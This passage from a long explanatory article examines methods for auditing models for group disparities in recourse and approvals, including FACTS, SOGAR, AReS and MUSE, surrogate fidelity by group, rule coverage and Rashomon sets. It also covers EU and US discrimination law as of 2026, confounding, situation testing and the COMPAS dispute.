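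The same conflict appears in the overall counts. Among the top tenth of groups in the Adult data, ranked by the share of people who can get recourse, 1,040 show women worse off and 39 show men worse off. When the ranking uses average recourse cost instead, the counts are 565 and 540. An auditor could therefore report a clear pattern against women or almost no pattern, depending on the definition. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) mentions another definition, a proposal that recourse should move people towards approved members of their own group.

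Some of the groups are also far too small. On COMPAS, one group with an infinite score is men over 45 with a felony charge and no juvenile record. The published percentages fit 14 white and 31 African-American defendants. Changing the charge to a misdemeanour would help one of the white defendants and none of the African-American ones, so the infinite score depends on a single person. In another top-ranked group, the percentages fit two white and six African-American defendants. The 1% threshold doesn't prevent this because FACTS applies it to the refused members of each race, and the test data contain only 745 refused defendants.

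Many of the changes are also impossible, since nobody can undo an arrest and a defendant doesn't choose the charge. FACTS can still show how a model responds to such features, but changes that people can't make don't give them useful recourse.

### SOGAR: one group for each person

AReS can give a person several pieces of advice or none. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments, only 0.5% to 1.5% of people fitted more than one rule. Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem when comparing groups. If a summary covers 90% of refused men and 60% of refused women, the average difficulty of the recommended changes excludes the other 40% of women.

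*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a shallow decision tree. The tool, SOGAR, sorts refused people using up to three yes-or-no questions each, which gives at most eight groups. Everyone in a group gets the same advice, which recommends at most three changes. Each person is in exactly one group, so the auditor counts nobody twice and leaves nobody out, and the groups' totals add up to the total for all refused people. Cases where the advice fails someone count against the advice.

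SOGAR scores each tree on two measures, loss and cost. Loss is the share of people for whom the advice fails. Cost is based on how far a person has to move relative to others, so raising an income from the 40th to the 55th percentile has a cost of 0.15. If the advice changes several features, only the largest move counts, so two changes of 15 percentiles have the same cost as one. This is a serious drawback for detecting unequal recourse. In the bank example at the start of this section, SOGAR could assign men and women the same cost even though women have to do twice as much.

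Lower-cost advice usually fails more often, so there is rarely a single best tree. A tree with cost 0.1 and loss 0.3 is neither better nor worse than one with cost 0.2 and loss 0.1. But a tree with cost 0.2 and loss 0.4 is worse than both, so SOGAR discards it. SOGAR returns every remaining trade-off, and these form the Pareto front. It solves each branch of the tree separately and reuses the results. If the search finishes, the front is guaranteed to be complete for the chosen tree depth, bands and list of changes.

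This table compares SOGAR with four other tools on German Credit, for a model made of boosted trees:

| Tool | Cost | Loss | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOGAR | 0.11 | 0.03 | 42 |
| CET, an earlier tree method | 0.13 | 0.31 | 174 |
| AReS | 0.19 | 0.65 | 680 |
| GLANCE, which merges clusters of similar people | 0.52 | under 0.01 | 9 |
| GLOBE-CE | 0.91 | 0.23 | 6 |

SOGAR had the lowest sum of cost and loss on all four datasets that Chatzis and colleagues tested. This is partly because they scored every tool with SOGAR's own cost measure and chose the SOGAR tree with the lowest sum, while the other tools supplied only one solution each. AReS did not finish within an hour on the Adult data.

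Chatzis and colleagues then used SOGAR to compare men and women in the Adult data. The model predicted a low income for 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. SOGAR returned 4,142 trees, and in 96.4% of them the sum of cost and loss was higher for women. On average, the advice failed for 67% of the women and 60% of the men predicted to have a low income, and its cost was 0.116 for women and 0.094 for men.

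Chatzis and colleagues conclude that a disparity across the whole front must come from the model rather than from the choice of trade-off. Examining the whole front does protect against an auditor who picks a convenient tree. But the 4,142 trees all describe the same model and the same people, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Many are also useless as advice, since the average tree fails to get most people a better decision. The gap is narrowest among the trees that rarely fail. Their advice fails slightly less often for women than for men, although women have to change more to follow it.

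Unlike FACTS, this comparison doesn't hold jobs, hours or marital status fixed, so differences in these may explain part of the gap.

Accounting for refusal rates also widens the recourse gap between women and men. On average, the advice requires about a quarter more change from women than from men. Multiplying each group's average by the share of that group with a low prediction, as Barrainkua and colleagues recommend, gives 0.100 for women, nearly twice the 0.052 for men. This is only a rough estimate, because SOGAR's average includes advice that doesn't work.

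## What is gained and lost by keeping the rules readable?

How much accuracy is lost by keeping rules readable depends on what the rules are for. If a rule set such as "black, female" only selects which people to count, keeping it short doesn't make the measured approval rate less accurate. But surrogate rules are meant to reproduce the model's predictions, and if they leave out a condition that matters, they get some people's predictions wrong. A reader may then misjudge how the model treats those people.

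### Describing a group in a few conditions

With a short rule set, anyone can check who belongs to a group and remove a condition to see whether it matters. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents an interactive tool for this kind of exploration and applies it to requests to language models that can lead to unsafe responses. Each request came with two responses. When a request contained a word from the cluster "enforcement, personnel" and one from the cluster "law, laws", both responses were unsafe 84% of the time. Requiring only the "enforcement" condition still gave a rate of 80%, while requiring only the "law" condition gave 52%. The "enforcement" condition therefore accounts for nearly all of the pattern.

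Three data scientists with long experience of comparing groups were interviewed before the tool was built. All three had trouble deciding which features to use and whether a difference between groups was real. They valued clear rules as a way to explain a model's behaviour to less technical colleagues.

A short description hides any variation within the group. Suppose a bank approves 240 of 600 Hispanic men aged 40 or over, which is 40%. It might approve 40% at every age, or 60% of the 400 men under 60 and none of the 200 aged 60 or over. The rule set and the approval rate are the same in both cases. A tester can add "aged 60 or over" to the description to check, but only if the smaller group stays above the support threshold and the feature is in the file.

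Sharp cutoffs cause a related problem. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a group defined by rules only approximates the population the reader has in mind. Their example is medical lab results sorted into "low", "normal" and "high". A value that is normal for one patient can be extreme compared with the general population, so any fixed cutoff puts some patients in the wrong group.

A short description also omits the reason for a disparity, although a reader may take "black, female" for the reason.

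Finally, some groups are too irregular for a short list of conditions. For example, a model might refuse everyone who has at least three of five yes-or-no characteristics, such as having a disability or being an immigrant, and approve everyone else. If the characteristics are unrelated and each applies to 20% of people, the refused group contains 5.8% of people, enough to pass a 5% support threshold. But to describe it with conditions joined by "and", a tester needs ten rule sets of three conditions each, and each of these covers only 0.8% of people. Even rule sets with two conditions cover only 4%. The search would drop them all and miss the refused group. The worst group it could report would be people with one particular characteristic, of whom the model refuses 18%.

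FairFictPlay, which defines groups by a weighted sum, can describe this group exactly. It would give each characteristic a weight of 1 and set the cutoff at 3. That happens to be easy to read as well ("at least three of these five"), but only because the weights are equal. A regression is more likely to produce something like this invented group:

0.83 × disabled + 0.41 × immigrant − 0.37 × female + 0.02 × age ≥ 1.6

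When a weighted sum of features defines a group, a reader has to calculate it to find out whether a particular person belongs. No single feature decides membership, since a higher age can make up for not being an immigrant. It's also hard to say who has been wronged, or to tell them. One could use the weighted sum to check whether there is a badly treated group, then search for short rule sets that roughly describe its members.

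### Rules that imitate a model

The standard measure of a surrogate is its fidelity:

fidelity = cases where the surrogate and the model give the same prediction ÷ all cases

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that fidelity works like an ordinary accuracy score, except that the model's output counts as the right answer. A surrogate with perfect fidelity therefore repeats all of the model's mistakes.

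An early method in this line, interpretable decision sets (2016), starts with a large pool of mined if-then rules and picks a small collection that predicts well and is easy to read. Its rules have no order. In the older format, the rule list, each rule after the first begins with "else if", so a reader who wants to understand the sixth rule must first check that none of the previous five applies. According to Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, the 2016 study found that people interpreted unordered rules faster and more accurately than rule lists.

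Decision sets were meant to make predictions themselves, but they become surrogates if they are trained on a model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. Lakkaraju and Caruana compared their own surrogate with decision sets trained this way. They describe fidelity and interpretability as competing objectives, because adding detail helps a surrogate match the model but makes it harder to understand.

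Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, developed that surrogate into a tool called MUSE. It keeps the format of an outer "if" with inner if-then rules, and an optimiser looks for the collection of rules with the best score. The score goes up for every person who fits at least one rule. It goes down for

- every case where a rule gives a person a different label from the model's
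- every condition in the rules
- every person who fits two rules at once
- every feature that appears in both an outer "if" and an inner one.

The user can set the weight of each part of the score, and also limits how many rules and regions there are and how many conditions an "if" can have. AReS later adapted the format and the score to recourse. MUSE's optimiser has the same weak guarantee.

Two features of this score matter for discrimination. It gives every person the same weight, so 25 errors count the same whether they are spread across the population or all concern one minority. It also doesn't count errors for people who fit no rule and so get the default label. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the disagreement term as the number of cases where the explanation and the model give different labels, but their formula only includes people who fit a rule.

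### A surrogate can be 97.5% faithful and show no disparity

Suppose a model judges 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom belong to a minority. It approves 10% of the minority and 60% of everyone else. A surrogate copies every decision about the majority but also approves 60% of the minority, adding 25 people the model rejects to the five it approves.

| | Applicants | Model approves | Surrogate approves | Same decision |
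|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 570 (60%) | 570 (60%) | 950 (100%) |
| Minority | 50 | 5 (10%) | 30 (60%) | 25 (50%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 575 (57.5%) | 600 (60%) | 975 (97.5%) |

The surrogate shows no disparity, although the model's real gap is 50 points. The surrogate's overall fidelity is 97.5%, which most people would consider excellent, but for the minority it matches the model in only half of cases.

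The overall fidelity does put a limit on how wrong the surrogate can be about a group, which is reached if all the errors fall on that group:

largest possible error in the group's approval rate = (1 − fidelity) ÷ group's share of all cases

If the rules disagree with the model on 2.5% of inputs, the rate they give for a 5% minority could be off by as much as 2.5% ÷ 5% = 50 points. To be sure of the minority's rate to within 5 points, a tester would need a fidelity of 99.75%, or 99.95% for a 1% minority.

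An optimiser like MUSE's may well not correct these errors by adding a rule for the minority. Say the surrogate has one rule that approves 600 people and another that refuses the other 400. The obvious repair is a third rule, "if minority, refuse", which matches the model's decision for 45 of the 50 people in the minority. But each of the 50 now fits two rules, and MUSE settles such conflicts in favour of the rule that agrees with the model more often. The approval rule agrees with it in 575 of 600 cases (95.8%) and the new rule in 45 of 50 (90%), so the surrogate still approves the same 30 people. The optimiser's score gets worse, because the new rule adds a condition, creates overlaps and introduces five errors without removing any.

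The repair works only if the approval rule also gets a condition that excludes the minority. The surrogate then predicts refusal for all 50 minority applicants. This is wrong in only five cases, so its fidelity rises to 99.5%. But it now shows a gap of 60 points, which is 10 points too large, so simple rules can exaggerate a disparity as well as hide it. Whether the optimiser chooses this version depends on how many extra conditions the user will accept in return for 20 fewer errors per 1,000 cases.

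MUSE, like AReS, lets the user restrict the outer "if" to chosen features. An auditor who chose race would get separate rules for each race, which would make a disparity easier to see. But the score still gives little weight to errors about a small group.

### Fidelity for each group

The problem in this invented example also occurs in practice. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity separately by sex or race for two kinds of model and four popular explanation methods. Some of these methods imitate a model across all its inputs, and others only around one person at a time. The data covered incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Average fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average.

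They also proved a theorem about what this does to a measured disparity. For any surrogate and any two groups:

surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error in one group − average error in the other

Here an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and an error is the surrogate's prediction minus the model's. The surrogate's gap and the model's gap are both differences between the groups' approval rates, taken in the same order. In the example above, the average error is (30 − 5) ÷ 50 = 0.5 for the minority and 0 for the majority, so the surrogate's gap is wrong by 50 percentage points.

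Equal fidelity in both groups isn't enough, because the direction of the errors in this formula also matters. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of each group, but its errors are all approvals in the minority and all refusals in the majority. It then understates the gap in approval rates by 20 percentage points. A report on surrogate rules should therefore give each group's fidelity along with the surrogate's and the model's approval rates. Anyone who can report these figures already has the model's real rates and should calculate the disparity from those. The surrogate rules are then useful only as a guide to what might be causing the disparity.

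When training the explanations, Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the fidelity gaps by balancing the groups in the data or giving more weight to the worse-off group. This reduced the gaps but didn't eliminate them, and the best method varied with the data. They also simulated people making decisions with the help of explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps may lead to less accurate decisions for some groups than for others. They left out intersectional groups because the samples would have been too small, so the figures don't cover groups like black women, for whom one would expect surrogates to do worse.

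Checking fidelity rule by rule is no substitute, although Yuan and colleagues have a good reason to do it, since each rule describes only some of the people. In the example, the two rules have fidelities of 95.8% and 100%, which both look high. All 25 errors are in the approval rule, but its 570 correct approvals of majority applicants keep its fidelity high.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude from their survey that explanations added after the fact can't certify that a model is fair. Rules that look faithful to a model can indeed understate its unfairness.

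### People whom no rule fits

Short lists of rules often leave many people out. The share of people who fit at least one rule is called coverage, and Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, measured it on 12 datasets. Their rules predict true outcomes rather than a model's decisions, but one of the methods is the 2016 decision sets, which researchers have also used as surrogates. These are the averages:

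| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Conditions in the longest rule | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRA (new) | 97% | 85% | 4 | 7 |
| GDY (new, faster) | 91% | 84% | 4 | 7 |
| DefragTrees | 90% | 76% | 10 | 6 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 35% | 82% | 4 | 8 |
| RIPPER | 31% | 80% | 5 | 7 |

On the Adult census data, the decision sets covered only 6% of people and were still 81% accurate. The other 94% got the default label. Most people in these data have a low income, so a default of "low income" is usually right. Someone who read the rules would learn how the program classifies the few people they cover, but nothing about how it treats everyone else.

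The people no rule covers can be the ones an auditor is looking for. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 applicants, no rule fits any of the 50 minority applicants. The surrogate would give them all the default label, which is the model's most common decision about them, a refusal. Its fidelity would be 99.5%, but a reader of the rules would see only how it treats the majority.

Results from the two new methods, GRA and GDY, suggest that short rules don't have to mean poor coverage. The methods' developers ran the comparison themselves and gave both methods the same starting rules as the decision sets. GRA first discards rules that are too inaccurate or too long, then repeatedly takes the rule that covers the most people and discards rules that overlap with it too much. However, a method that always prefers the widest coverage will reach small groups last. If a minority makes up 5% of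 the records, 97% coverage could still leave out three fifths of it.

*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) gives small groups a better chance of appearing in the rules. It builds surrogate rules from itemsets that are strongly associated with one prediction, even if they are rare. In the example, "minority" would be a strong candidate because 90% of minority applicants are refused, even though they make up only 5% of all applicants. However, rare patterns can also show strong associations by chance. The method had higher fidelity than its rivals, including MUSE, on two of the tabular datasets and all three text datasets.

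### Length, and the choice among equally good rules

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested how many rules AReS needs. On all three datasets, the share of refused people for whom the advice worked stopped rising at about 10 to 15 rules. The 2016 research suggests that people can reason with that many, so Rawal and Lakkaraju conclude that AReS doesn't sacrifice accuracy for readability.

This seems right for the population as a whole, at least on these datasets, but it's less reassuring for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of refused people, a new rule that helped all of them would raise the accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is hard to see on a graph. The curve can therefore look flat while a minority still gets useless advice. Accuracy can also level off at a low value, as AReS's weak results on the German Credit data show.

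Several good rule sets usually exist for a given length and accuracy. The set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one is called the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses describe the same event differently. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) presents algorithms to list or sample the members of such sets, some of which contain up to 100 million. Each member is a rule set that predicts "yes" for anyone who fits at least one of its rules. Its score is its error rate plus a penalty for every rule, and it belongs to the Rashomon set if that score is below a chosen limit.

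On the COMPAS records, the rule sets that Ciaperoni and colleagues found had accuracies between 56% and 65%, but their statistical parity by race and by sex varied widely. That accuracy range isn't very narrow. Always predicting that a defendant won't reoffend is right about 55% of the time and gives perfect parity, so some of the less accurate rule sets may look fair because they hardly distinguish between defendants. However, the paper also shows two rule sets with nearly the same accuracy and very different parity by race.

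A court that wants to use readable rules to make predictions may therefore be able to choose fairer ones with little loss of accuracy. But anyone who reads only one rule set could mistake its disparity for a fact about the data. These rule sets make predictions themselves, but surrogates have the same problem. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a surrogate with a fidelity of 97.5% could show a gap of anywhere between 0 and 62 points, depending on where its 25 errors fall. An auditor who relies on surrogate rules should build several sets and check whether they show similar disparities.

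### Do readers notice more?

Keeping the rules readable is only worthwhile if people who read them understand the model better. Some evidence suggests that they do, but the studies are small.

Rawal and Lakkaraju ran three comparisons, each with a model they had biased against one racial group. Each participant saw either AReS's rules, with race in the outer "if", or averages of the advice that another method, AR-LIME, had produced for each person. Participants then said whether the model was biased against a particular racial group and, if so, how.

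| Biased model | Noticed the bias: AReS | Noticed: averages | Described it correctly: AReS | Described: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of rules | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 88.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested whether people could notice bias in a model that was itself a list of rules. The test had 21 participants, but they excluded one because the two evaluators disagreed about that person's answer. Nine of the ten people who used AReS noticed the bias, compared with two of the ten who did not use it. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance, but the test favoured AReS because the model had the same format as AReS's output.

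Another 36 people took part in the other two comparisons, and the percentages fit groups of nine. For the neural network, eight of nine people noticed the bias with AReS and four of nine with AR-LIME. If the two kinds of explanation were equally good, chance would still give AReS a lead at least this large about 7% of the time. For logistic regression, people using AReS were no better at noticing the bias and slightly better at describing it. AR-LIME approximates the model with linear formulas, which suit logistic regression well, and this may explain why its averages were just as useful there.

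A more basic weakness of the figures for noticing bias is that all three models were biased, so a participant who answered "yes" without reading anything would have been right. A study also has to include fair models to test whether readable rules help people tell them from biased ones. The participants' descriptions of the bias are better evidence, since it's harder to guess which group the model disfavours and how. Between 30% and 44% of the people who saw AReS's rules still failed to describe the bias correctly. They also didn't have to search for the disfavoured group, because the rules they saw were already organised by race.

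Yuan and colleagues tested whether people can read surrogate rules. Their tool draws the rules as a tree in which conditions on the same feature line up. Twenty-four volunteers, many of them new to such diagrams, answered questions about the rules with very few mistakes, and seven experts from a private bank used the tool on financial data. This shows that people can understand what a rule means, but they can still be misled if the rule doesn't describe the model accurately.

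Berendt and Preibusch (2014), in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*, tested decisions instead of explanations. They recruited 215 people in the US through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them loan applications to assess. Some played a bank clerk who should avoid discriminating, and others a citizen or policy adviser who should detect discrimination. Each person used one of three versions of data mining support: an ordinary version that ignored discrimination, one that kept a fixed list of sensitive features out of the patterns, or an exploratory one that let the user examine them. The last two both led to significantly more correct decisions than the ordinary version.

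This study is larger than the others, but dividing participants between two roles and three kinds of support left only about 36 people for each combination. The participants weren't real bank clerks, and the loans were fictional. The result also concerns support with individual decisions, which is a different task from reading a list of groups that a model treats badly. A later article, *Toward Accountable Discrimination-Aware Data Mining*, examines the reasons people gave in a large experiment on loan decisions and argues that discrimination typically arises from human and machine reasoning together, so a test of the software alone can miss it.

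The Divisi study is closer to how a professional would search for groups. Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists use the tool for about an hour each, on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. The participants had to find which passengers tended to be dissatisfied and where a model predicting satisfaction made the most errors. All of them found groups quickly, and some of the results surprised them. Four had expected complaints about delays, but delays rarely appeared in the rules. One of them wrote a rule for long delays and confirmed that dissatisfaction was lower in that group than in the groups the tool had listed.

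Many participants preferred short rules. Six adjusted the simplicity setting, either to get to know the data or to have rules they could explain to a client. Of the nine who used a map of the groups, six noticed that several rules described much the same passengers and dropped the duplicates. One began with the top five groups and found that three covered nearly all the dissatisfied passengers.

Five of the 13 participants wondered whether a pattern was due to chance or to correlated features. Divisi tests its rules on separate data to reduce false discoveries, but it doesn't show whether a difference is statistically significant, which one participant asked to see. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't compare the tool with another way of working, and, unlike the DivExplorer study with 35 students, theirs had no planted pattern to find. The participants found the rules useful, but nobody measured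 how many of their conclusions were correct.

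## When does a disparity found by a rule amount to discrimination?

A search through rule sets finds numerical disparities. Whether a disparity is discrimination depends on why the model treats a group differently and whether the people who use the model have a good enough reason for the difference.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A bank discriminates directly if its model deducts points for being a woman. With few exceptions, the bank can't defend the deduction by showing that it makes the model's predictions more accurate.

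Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A bank that applies such a rule has a defence if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A minimum income for loans, for example, might exclude far more women than men and still be lawful.

US lawyers similarly distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes disparate impact in lending as policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

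Data miners use the European terms "direct" and "indirect" discrimination differently. Ruggieri and colleagues, who devised extended lift, look for direct discrimination when the records contain the sensitive feature, so that a rule can mention it, and for indirect discrimination when the records omit it. In their system, a high refusal rate for black applicants would count as direct discrimination even if the bank never looked at anyone's race.

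Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, which comes from disliking a group, from statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the group's average performance. Statistical discrimination can be illegal even when it is profitable. It is also the kind to expect from a trained model, which has no dislikes but learns whatever averages help it predict.

Approval rates alone can't show which kind of discrimination has occurred, if any. Changing only a person's recorded sex or race, as Themis does, and checking whether the decision changes can reveal direct discrimination. If the model never receives those features, this test finds nothing, even though the model may still rely on a proxy, a non-sensitive feature correlated with a sensitive one.

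### What a disparity proves

Under EU law, a person who complains of discrimination must present facts from which a court may presume it, and a statistical disparity can be enough. Lawyers call such facts prima facie evidence. The defendant, such as a bank, must then prove that it didn't discriminate or that it can justify the rule.

Cases under Title VII, the US job discrimination law, follow a similar sequence. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker wins if the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served the business equally well with less harm to the affected group.

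A mined rule set helps only with the start of that sequence. It identifies the people who do badly but not the practice that causes this, which may be an income cutoff, a gap in the data or something hard to find in a neural network. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a statistical disparity isn't enough in a housing case unless the plaintiff can point to the policy that causes it. Opaque models are easier to challenge under Title VII, because plaintiffs can challenge a whole decision process if they can show that its parts can't be separated.

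Courts disagree about whether a disparity that appears only for a combination of traits is discrimination. In the bank example from the first section, the model approves 50% of each sex and of each race but only 5% of black women. In *Parris* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that two grounds combined, in that case age and sexual orientation, can't establish discrimination when neither does so alone. A 2023 EU directive on equal pay does recognise combinations that include sex. US courts have disagreed since the 1970s about black women's claims of combined race and sex discrimination.

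A lawyer might get around this by treating sex as the context. Among women, the bank refuses 95% of black applicants and 35% of white ones, which looks like an ordinary case about race. A court might not accept this argument, since the bank could reply that it favours black applicants among men.

The other side will also ask how many groups the search checked before finding this one. Ruggieri and colleagues note that statistical validation is customary in court, especially when a rule covers very few cases. Ruggieri and Turini (2016) argue in *A KDD process for discrimination discovery* that practitioners and legal scholars will accept such methods only if data miners provide case studies and a more settled procedure.

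### US law in late 2026

How much a disparity matters legally in the US now depends heavily on the kind of decision. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

The change has gone furthest in credit. From 1977, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable without intending to discriminate. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and stated in *12 CFR Part 1002* that the Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination when it supervises lenders,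 which a table of approval rates doesn't provide.

Courts may overturn this rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau on 29 October, in what Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes as the second case against the rule.

In housing, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision confirming that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact still stands. The decision also added safeguards against what Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) calls "abusive" cases. Despite that title, the housing department had only proposed to remove its regulations, and the removal was still a proposal in its August 2026 notice (HUD, 2026). Removing them would leave it to the courts to decide when disparate impact amounts to discrimination.

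The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, so if a rule search finds that a lender's model refuses nearly all black women, the finding could support a disparate-impact claim over mortgages. The federal regulator would disregard the same finding for car loans.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, and the Supreme Court has read it as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The health department did the same on 24 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. But for employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself in 1991, so agencies can stop enforcing it but can't repeal it.

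Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In September, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

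HUD makes the same argument at greater length. It says an organisation may not know about a disparity until it investigates, so the threat of liability forces it to analyse its results by race and then tempts it to balance them by race, which is itself discrimination. The argument has some merit, because some of the repairs in earlier sections closed a gap by changing predictions for one group without any evidence about its members. But an organisation that measures a disparity doesn't have to respond that way. A lender can instead drop a requirement that never predicted repayment, which helps everyone who failed it.

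### One gap, two readings

Suppose a bank approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B. A search would report a gap of 20 points. Now divide the applicants by income:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 24 of 80 approved (30%) | 12 of 40 approved (30%) |
| High income | 16 of 20 approved (80%) | 48 of 60 approved (80%) |
| All | 40 of 100 approved (40%) | 60 of 100 approved (60%) |

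The bank treats the groups alike at each level of income. The whole gap arises because 80% of group A has a low income, compared with 40% of group B. Statisticians call income a confounder because it is related to both the group and the decision.

On one reading, income explains the gap and the bank has done nothing wrong. People who earn more are better able to repay, and the bank would have approved the same share of group B if its members had earned as little.

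But the table is equally consistent with unfair treatment. Group A may earn less because employers pay its members less for the same work. Comparing only people with equal incomes then leaves the effect of that unfairness out of the calculation, although it still affects group A's members. The bank might also have chosen income because it separates the groups, or might give it far more weight than is justified.

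Data on repayment can help determine whether a gap in approvals amounts to discrimination, which more data on approvals can't settle. If 70% of low earners and 95% of high earners repay, the bank has a reason to consider income. If the figures are 93% and 95%, it will struggle to justify a 50-point difference in approvals. And if a record of paying rent on time predicts repayment just as well as income but produces an approval gap of only 8 points, the bank has a less harmful alternative. A rule set contains none of this information, and even with perfect repayment data, a court would still have to decide how much of society's unfairness a bank should have to correct.

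Confounding can also hide a disparity. Here is another bank:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4 of 20 approved (20%) | 24 of 60 approved (40%) |
| High income | 56 of 80 approved (70%) | 36 of 40 approved (90%) |
| All | 60 of 100 approved (60%) | 60 of 100 approved (60%) |

Group A's approval rate is 20 points lower at both income levels, but its higher incomes offset this gap in the overall rate. TestSGD's rule sets leave out features like income, so TestSGD would give this bank a perfect score and miss that the bank holds group A to a higher standard.

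### Comparing similar people

The simplest remedy is to add the other features to the rule as a context, as extended lift does. For example, the tester compares A with B among low earners and again among high earners. This works well for one or two features. With ten, almost no two people share a context, and the groups become so small that disparities could easily be due to chance again.

Situation testing avoids exact matches. It began as a field experiment in which researchers send out pairs of testers, or pairs of applications, that differ only in race or sex. The audits that change only the name on a job application do this to a language model. With past records, nobody can send a second applicant, so the analyst looks for people who were already similar:

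1. Take a refused member of group A.
2. Find, say, the five most similar applicants in group A and the five most similar in group B.
3. Subtract the refusal rate among the five from B from the rate among the five from A.
4. Flag the person if the difference exceeds a limit chosen in advance.

If the bank refused four of the five neighbours from group A and one of the five from group B, the difference is 60 percentage points. Unlike a group rate, this difference is evidence about an individual, and the analyst can then mine rules that describe the people flagged. But with only ten neighbours, a bank that refused half of all applicants at random would produce a difference of at least 60 points for about one person in 18.

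A propensity score reduces many features to one number, the probability that a person belongs to group A given everything else in the file. In the first table above, 80 of the 120 low earners belong to group A, so their score is 2/3. For high earners it is 20 ÷ 80 = 1/4. The analyst can match people with similar scores, or reweight group B until it resembles group A:

weight = score ÷ (1 − score)

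Each low earner in B then counts as 2 people and each high earner as 1/3 of a person. Group B's weighted approvals are 12 × 2 + 48 × 1/3 = 40, out of 40 × 2 + 60 × 1/3 = 100 people. That is 40%, the same as group A. With income as the only feature, we could see this directly from the table, but the same calculation works with twenty features.

Ferrara describes a related test, CONDOR, for rankings from a system whose workings the auditor can't see. It removes from the ranking whatever the relevant features can predict, does the same for the sensitive feature, and tests whether the two remainders are related. If they are, people with the same relevant features get different ranks depending on their group.

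All these methods depend on which features the analyst counts as relevant. If a model never receives race, two people with identical inputs get identical predictions. An analyst who matches people on every input will find no racial gap, even if some inputs correlate closely with race. For example, an analyst who matches applicants on neighbourhood would find no racial gap at a bank that refuses loans based only on neighbourhood. So the analyst must decide beforehand which features are legitimate reasons for a decision, which is largely a legal and moral judgement.

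Another method in Ferrara's thesis, the Equal Treatment Inspector, looks for proxies in how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. It calculates these contributions using Shapley values, then trains a second model to predict people's group from them alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is reaching its predictions differently for different groups. This can detect a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, even if the approval rates are equal as a result. It would also flag the bank in the first table, because income lowers the scores of group A more often, but that would not settle whether income is a fair reason.

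ProPublica made such an adjustment in its study of COMPAS. The tool gave medium or high scores to 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a ratio of about 1.7. ProPublica then used a regression to compare defendants of the same age and sex, with similar criminal histories and the same record of later arrests. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

The adjustment accounts for part of the gap. The rest needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the tool used race, which was not among its inputs. The COMPAS questionnaire did include questions such as whether a parent had ever been in prison, and the remaining gap could come from the answers. The tool's defenders and critics would disagree about whether such answers are risk factors or proxies for race.

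### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about COMPAS concerned its mistakes. ProPublica's counts give these rates (the police arrested 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants again within two years):

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
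| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

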